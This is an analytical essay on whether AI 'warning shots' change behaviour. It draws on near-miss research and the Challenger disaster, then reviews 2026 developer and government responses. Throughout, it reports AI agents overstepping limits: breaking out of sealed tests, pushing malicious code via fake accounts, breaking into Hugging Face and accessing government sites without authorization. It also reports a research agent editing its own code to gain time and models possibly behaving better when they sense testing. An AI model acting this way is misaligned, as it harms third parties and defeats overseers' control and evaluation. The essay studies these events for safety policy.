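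Investigators with good access can still disagree. AISI published a report on its incident alongside Anthropic's report in October. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested and that newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' greater awareness of being tested. If AISI is right to worry about awareness, the clean results are weak evidence of how those models will behave in real use.

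### Lucky escapes that look like successes

People often misread a warning even when they have all the facts. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley demonstrated this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked students, NASA staff and contractors to evaluate a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Participants read one of three endings:

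- The spacecraft worked without any trouble.
- The flaw caused a problem, but the sun happened to be in the right position and the spacecraft could still send its data.
- The flaw caused the same problem, the sun was in the wrong position, and the mission failed.

The manager made the same decisions in all three cases. Participants judged the manager about as favorably after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free flight, and less favorably after the failure.

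Treating a near miss as a success can make engineers greatly underestimate the danger. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a spacecraft design has a certain flaw. If it does, the flaw causes a malfunction in half of all flights, and half of those malfunctions destroy the spacecraft. Before the first flight, the chance of losing it is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%. After a trouble-free flight, the chance of a loss on the next one falls to about 1.3%. After a near miss, in which the spacecraft malfunctions but survives, the engineers know that the flaw is real, and the chance rises to 25%. If they treat the near miss as a success, they will still estimate 1.3%, which is too low by a factor of about 19.

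In another of the experiments, participants operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on when a storm might damage it. Those who knew the rover had survived earlier storms by luck were more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that a near miss makes the same stated probability feel less dangerous. If they are right, giving engineers better estimates of a risk may not be enough to make them act on it.

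In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a whole organization can make this mistake over several years. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but engineers found such damage after the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981. They studied it, judged the risk acceptable and continued to fly. Each safe return with damaged seals seemed to confirm their judgment, and they came to regard more severe damage as normal too.

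Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that the engineers and managers at every step followed NASA's procedures for accepting a risk, so nobody inside the program thought they were breaking rules.

The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold might stop the seals from working. Their managers overruled them. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the discussion had focused on flights with damaged seals. Those flights alone showed no clear link between damage and temperature, but the link was clear once flights with undamaged seals were included. Seals were damaged on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above. The air temperature at Challenger's launch was about 36°F.

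The closest parallel in AI may be a fault that a developer has documented and come to accept. Anthropic said its earlier system cards had already described the biased reasoning and recklessness behind its models' break-ins. Publishing a fault is much better than hiding it, but a fault that appears in one system card after another can start to look like a normal property of the product, particularly if it hasn't led to anything terrible.

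### The Lemoine effect

*What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* gives another reason why early AI failures are easy to dismiss. People laugh when a small child coldly threatens to kill them, because they know that nearly all children grow up to be decent adults. Parents of a child with a severe developmental disorder, who may have to look after a large adult with a three-year-old's self-control, would find such threats chilling. A chatbot's threats seem funny for the same reason a small child's usually do, but nobody has similar grounds for confidence about the chatbot's successors.

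Early false alarms can make later warnings easier to dismiss. In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person is the first to raise each alarm about AI, when the technology is still too weak to justify it. Others rightly dismiss the claim. When the technology improves and the same concern becomes reasonable, it sounds like one that people have already refuted.

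Yudkowsky and Soares named the Lemoine effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. People ridiculed Lemoine, and later models' claims to be conscious drew little attention. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think Lemoine was right, but they point out that science fiction had long treated a machine's claim to have feelings as a clear threshold. When machines made the claim, developers trained and instructed them to make it less often. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same pattern in early cases of deception and attempted escape, including one in which a research agent from Sakana AI tried to edit its own code to give itself more time.

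Familiarity plausibly dulls the response to warnings, but Yudkowsky and Soares overstate the effect when they apply it to all alarms over AI. By 2026, models had been trying to escape from laboratory tests for years, yet the break-ins at real companies led members of Congress to demand testimony, according to the OECD database. The effect seems limited to repeats of familiar events, such as another failed escape in a laboratory, while incidents with real victims still attract attention.

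### When a smarter model seems to be the cure

An alarming failure can also lead people to build more capable AI. In Bostrom's story of the treacherous turn, accidents become rarer as AI improves, and people conclude that smarter systems are safer. In a modern version from If Anyone Builds It, a terrorist tricks an AI into helping to make a biological weapon. AI companies respond that the trick worked only because the model was too dumb to detect it, and that the solution is a smarter model.

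The companies in this story could be right about the trick. Many failures do come from incompetence, and better models make fewer of them. The trouble starts when people count those failures together with failures caused by a wrong goal. Suppose each new version of a system makes half as many mistakes as the last, while its growing skill doubles the number of failures caused by a wrong goal:

| Version | Failures from mistakes | Failures from a wrong goal | Total |
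|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 34 |

A company that tracked only total failures would see steady improvement up to version 4, by which time failures from the wrong goal had increased eightfold. Sorting the failures by cause could reveal the problem in version 2 or 3, but this requires logs that public reports usually lack.

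In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 did far more harm than the less capable Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5.1 did much less harm than Mythos 5. Someone who knew only the second result could easily, and wrongly, credit the improvement to Mythos 5.1's greater intelligence.

### Ordinary engineering faults

Other critics think people read too much into these incidents. In Techdirt, Glyn Moody calls talk of agents going "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, good for clickbait headlines but likely to obscure many important issues. There is considerable evidence for this view. Irregular's misconfiguration connected Claude to the internet, OpenAI gave the same login to agents that were supposed to be isolated, and about a third of ExploitGym's tasks could not be solved as intended. Engineers know how to fix such problems, and headlines about a machine rebellion don't help them do so.

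The engineering explanation, a bad network setting, shows how Mythos 5 was able to publish a malicious package, but not why it did so after reasoning that this would be an attack. Anthropic blames both a failure of operational security and the model's behavior. Experiments support the view that both the model and its setting matter. Anthropic's models behaved very differently from one another in similar exercises, and OpenAI's models attacked infrastructure far less often when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Neither finding requires assuming that an agent resents its owners.

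False alarms can also do harm. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a policy paper that begins its account of extreme rhetoric with Lemoine, warns that such rhetoric can push lawmakers into strict rules that discourage or stop useful innovation. Overreacting can also be expensive for a developer. Suppose stopping a test after an alert costs $20,000 and a break-in would cost $10 million. If one alert in 100 would otherwise lead to a break-in, stopping every time costs $2 million for each break-in prevented, much less than the break-in would. If the figure is one in 1,000, stopping every time costs $20 million for each break-in prevented, and the developer would do better to investigate first.

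To judge an alert, a developer needs to know how many similar alerts were not followed by an incident. Incident reports leave those alerts out, much as the engineers discussing Challenger's seals left out the flights whose seals were undamaged.

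## Whether warnings change what developers and governments do

People can notice a failure, understand it and still do nothing. In 2026, researchers who want to halt the development of more capable AI published a framework for predicting whether a warning shot will lead to an effective response. It has eight conditions:

1. Likely: the event has to happen at all.
2. Timely: it has to come early enough for people to prevent something worse.
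3. Visceral: it has to make a strong impression.
4. Sudden: if events unfold slowly, people get used to each step.
5. Unexpected: it has to surprise people enough to make them reconsider what they believe.
6. Attributed to AI: people have to believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
7. Met with backlash: it has to turn people against further AI development, not persuade them to invest more in AI.
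8. Matched by a ready policy: officials need a well-developed proposal, with people in a position to argue for it.

The researchers applied these conditions to several possible events. If terrorists used AI to create a pandemic, the event would be visceral and sudden. But investigators might never prove that AI had helped, and governments would probably use more AI to fight the disease. An AI-assisted attack on a fuel or power network would be easier to attribute, but companies might respond by buying AI for defense. The researchers concluded that there may well never be a warning shot that leads to an appropriate response.

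People's gut reaction to an event depends more on what they see than on its technical severity. In 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American pipeline company, never reached the pipeline's control systems, but the company suspended operations and drivers began panic buying fuel. A more sophisticated cyberattack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security profession.

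### A pandemic and a plane crash

COVID-19 looked like an ideal warning about dangerous virus research. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about laboratory leaks, and especially about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or contagious. Then the pandemic caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths. Researchers still disagree about whether a laboratory accident started it.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that even a remote chance of this should have been enough to ban the riskiest research, since few laboratories do it and its benefits have been negligible. A 5% chance would mean an expected 750,000 to 1.75 million deaths. Yet in August 2025 such research continued around the world with few restrictions, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The issue had also become more political, which may have made a ban harder than before the pandemic.

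The pandemic was visceral and sudden, and a policy was available. It failed as a warning mainly because nobody could establish that research had caused it.

Aviation is a more encouraging precedent. In June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. President Eisenhower had already appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to plan improvements to air traffic control, and in 1957 Curtis recommended a single federal aviation agency. Congress created one in August 1958, after two more airliners collided with military jets that spring. The reform lasted, and according to If Anyone Builds It, fatal accidents now occur less than once in 20 million flight hours.

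Even this success took two years and further deaths, and it relied on planning that had begun before the accident. It also had an advantage that AI regulation may lack. Better traffic control allowed airlines to fly more planes, while a slowdown in AI would cost developers money, at least in the short term.

Governments can also respond to a crisis with a policy that was prepared in advance but doesn't address the cause. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks to justify doing so, though Iraq had little to do with them. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that politicians could similarly use a minor AI accident to justify banning superintelligence, but only if people in government were already prepared.

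### Accidents that could lead to a ban

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne consider how humanity might come to ban research into more powerful AI. They see three obstacles: people disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, governments and companies want its benefits, and each developer expects its rivals to continue if it stops. An accident could reduce the disagreement by persuading people of the danger. It could also help rivals coordinate by making one capability the obvious thing to ban.

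Larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this trade-off.

| Accident | Chance that it happens in time | Chance that it then leads to a ban | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| Very large | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |

With these numbers, a ban is most likely after a medium accident. A near miss might partly avoid the trade-off, because it can show how bad an outcome could have been without anyone suffering it. Cappelen and colleagues think a near miss might be enough.

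They add that AI must clearly have caused the accident, and that there must be no easy fix. People will be tempted to blame human error or to assume that engineers can remove the feature that caused it.

Their main precedents are the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which injured nobody. They point out that no one has since built an American nuclear power plant from scratch. The two reactors that opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were additions to an existing plant. Three Mile Island suggests that a warning can change policy without many victims. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and no country has banned them.

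In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred argue that accidents might not come in time and that widespread job losses could create more pressure for a ban. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt this because labor unrest has usually delayed new technology rather than stopped it. Unrest in one country also does little to change policy in another, and a country that kept developing AI could gain a large economic lead. A national ban that followed an accident would face the same problem.

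### What developers did after July

In a 2024 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI did not yet present a "clear and present danger" that could force an industry to do what the government wanted. The July break-in at Hugging Face seems to have changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he cited the break-in and AI's growing ability to build its successors as reasons for slowing down. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

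OpenAI had already announced a slowdown on August 18. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources into safety.

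The slowdown did not stop releases for long. By September 11, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so heavy that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) also reported that chief executive Sam Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement might be difficult. A company short of computing power has less to lose from a pause, so it is hard to tell how much of its motive is safety and how much is limited capacity.

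Later in September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. It then paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company was also holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" because of unauthorized behavior.

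OpenAI withheld a finished model it could have sold, which is the clearest evidence that warnings changed its behavior. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month.

OpenAI also changed how it trains and tests its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Models are trained without internet access, and if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). On July 19, by comparison, responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the first alert. The 35 seconds do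 not include the time staff take to decide, so the automatic stop, which requires no decision, could help more.

Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The company said no security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later models.

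AI time horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 months, a rate at which they grow by about 30% in six weeks and 9% in 14 days. Six weeks is therefore a substantial delay for one company, but it is much shorter than the seven months Anthropic took to discover its January break-in. Anthropic can also cancel a voluntary delay. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

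Employees at AI companies had been pressing for more. On July 28, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei adopted the letter's phrase in September. In November 2026, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought developers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training.

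Internal warnings have not always changed what developers do. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Some critics doubt the companies' sincerity. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, as saying that OpenAI's investors hear its stories of danger as stories of power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. These doubts are good reasons not to rely on companies' statements alone. But they explain less well why OpenAI would withhold a product, since it could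 have boasted about the model's power and still sold it.

### What governments did

The US government had begun to act before the break-in. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a framework for checking the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. That month, the administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and to approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*).

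The US government's main response to the summer's failures was a voluntary agreement. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but mentions future laws only vaguely. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. OpenAI unveiled products designed to make AI more persistent and independent on the day it signed.

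In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the frontier advances. Amodei suggested that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Under the proposal, states could still pass stricter laws, and complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

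Sacks has opposed this approach throughout. In September, he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return and argued that product liability should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic." In December, Axios' *AI leaders beg* reported that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself.

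The charge matters because rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. In October, Sacks warned that a bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley because it defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ basic calculations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As computing becomes cheaper, small companies may well pass that threshold. But Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's proposal in June also had a financial test, which limited it to companies that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. A law with such a test would exempt most startups.

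Liability alone is unlikely to be enough. A company can pay for a deleted database but not for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it weigh the full risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability is vital but insufficient.

Representative Greg Casar called for regulation within days of OpenAI's disclosure. In September, he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

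On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). If California wins, developers will have a financial reason to act on early signs like those OpenAI missed in May and June.

OpenAI also reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the EU may be able to punish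 companies for unsafe products but not for unsafe tests they run before release.

International agreements have been weaker. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) points out that the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed it. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a separate step by the White House, an incident reporting hotline with China.

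### How the July incident scores

The Hugging Face break-in meets some of the eight conditions clearly and others only in part.

| Condition | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Met | It happened |
| Timely | Met | Hugging Face could still lock the agents out |
| Visceral | Mostly not met | Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small |
| Sudden | Met | OpenAI's disclosure in July created a single news event, though the failures had built up since May |
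| Unexpected | Partly met | It surprised much of the public, but some experts had predicted such failures and others blamed the disabled safeguards |
| Attributed to AI | Met | OpenAI itself said that its models had done it |
| Met with backlash | Partly met | It strengthened calls for a slowdown, but investment and releases continued |
| Matched by a ready policy | Partly met | Proposals for mandatory testing existed, but Congress had not agreed on one |

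*AI Survival Stories* adds the condition that there be no easy fix, which the incident meets less well. OpenAI could disconnect its training from the internet, remove shared logins and discard unsolvable tasks. These repairs were sensible, but they made it easier to treat the problem as one company's poor security.

The incident drew a larger response than the little harm it did would suggest. It persuaded people who already understood the technology, and a detailed investigation gave them something to study. Legislators and the public may need a more visceral event to be persuaded. The framework therefore seems better at predicting when governments will pass laws than when engineers will change their practices.

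### Which responses the incident caused

Developers and governments that acted after the July incident may have done so for other reasons. The evidence that the incident prompted them is strongest where they named it and had not already been doing the same thing.

| Response | Kind | Connection to the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August slowdown | Change in practice | Strong: OpenAI named the incident as one of two reasons |
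| OpenAI's September pause and withheld model | Change in practice | Indirect: newer incidents and test results came first |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Change in practice | Strong: Amodei proposed them in the essay that named the incident |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Change in practice | Weak: Anthropic said no security incident prompted it |
| The employees' letter | Statement | Uncertain: it appeared a week after the disclosure |
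| The White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Moderate: it followed the wider run of failures |
| The Paris Call | Voluntary agreement | Uncertain |
| The proposed superintelligence ban | Bill, not law | Moderate: one sponsor had called for regulation after the disclosure |
| California's lawsuit | Legal action, undecided | Strong: the complaint concerns the attack |
| The planned EU investigations | Legal action, not yet open | Strong: they concern the break-ins at both companies |

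Amodei called for binding rules only partly because of the incident. In June, he had already asked for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. He had also complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that policy moves far more slowly than AI. The incident added the case for slowing development itself.

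By early December, the incident had led to changes inside companies, many statements and two sets of legal action. The legal action had not yet forced a developer to do anything, and neither the proposed ban nor Amodei's plan had become law. But Congress took two years to create the aviation agency after the Grand Canyon collision, so the lack of new laws after five months does not show that the warning failed.

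### Why one developer does not stop alone

A developer that takes a warning seriously may still continue if it expects its rivals to continue. Suppose two developers would each lose 100 in a disaster. The chance of a disaster is 10% if both continue, 8% if one pauses and 4% if both pause. A developer that pauses alone loses 20 in business to its rival. If both pause, each loses 3 from the delay. The table shows the average result for one developer.

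| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer continues | −10 | +12 |
| Developer pauses | −28 | −7 |

Both developers do better if both pause (−7) than if both continue (−10), but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Continuing would still be the better choice for each if a warning shot made a disaster seem twice as bad. If its rival continued, a developer would pause only if it expected to lose more than 1,000 in a disaster, because pausing alone reduces the chance of one by two percentage points. A law that fined developers 20 for continuing would make pausing the better choice for both.

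The example leaves out the harm to everyone else, which the developers have even less reason to consider. Cappelen and colleagues make the same point about real companies, which would get most of the rewards of success but bear only part of the risk.

Amodei argues that American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it in a six-week delay. Amodei also considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In the September essay, he therefore proposed that democratic countries coordinate with each other, then seek agreement with rivals such as China. Companies would need government support for some forms of coordination, because the law makes them difficult.

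Amodei believes competition can also improve safety, through what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, rival companies become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that its success pushes others to build superintelligence faster. The race to the top can plausibly spread cheap practices, such as outside evaluators, but is much less likely to spread long pauses, because a company that refuses to pause can take customers from one that does.

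### Preparing a response in advance

Since warnings are often ambiguous and competition discourages delay, several writers argue that people should decide what to do before a warning comes. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that nobody should wait for a clear alarm, and that governments can use one only if people inside them have already begun to prepare. Cappelen and colleagues use the term "accident leveraging" for working hard to turn an accident into effective policy. They stress that this does not mean causing accidents.

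A developer could prepare a simple response in advance, such as agreeing that if any agent reaches the internet from a sealed test, all similar runs will stop until outside evaluators have read the transcripts. OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide on June 27 whether to stop the run, and they advised against it. Under such a rule, the agents' use of the internet in May would have stopped the tests weeks earlier, without anyone having to predict an attack on Hugging Face.

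People can also agree on a rule more easily before they know whose model will break it. Once they know, the company responsible has a product to protect, and its rivals can gain an advantage.

Fixed rules have drawbacks. Developers will lose time if they have to stop for every minor alert, and campaigners who expect warnings to bring political victories may exaggerate weak evidence. Rules based on observable events, such as unauthorized access to another company's computers, leave less room for exaggeration than rules based on how frightening a model seems.

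A promise to stop also does little if the company can withdraw it when stopping becomes expensive, as Anthropic did in February. Embedded evaluators would help outsiders learn whether a company had kept its promise, but they could not force the company to keep it. That would take a contract or a law, and legislators can draft a law before the next incident. They will probably find restrictions harder to impose as businesses come to depend on AI, which Cappelen and colleagues describe as a possible point of no return.
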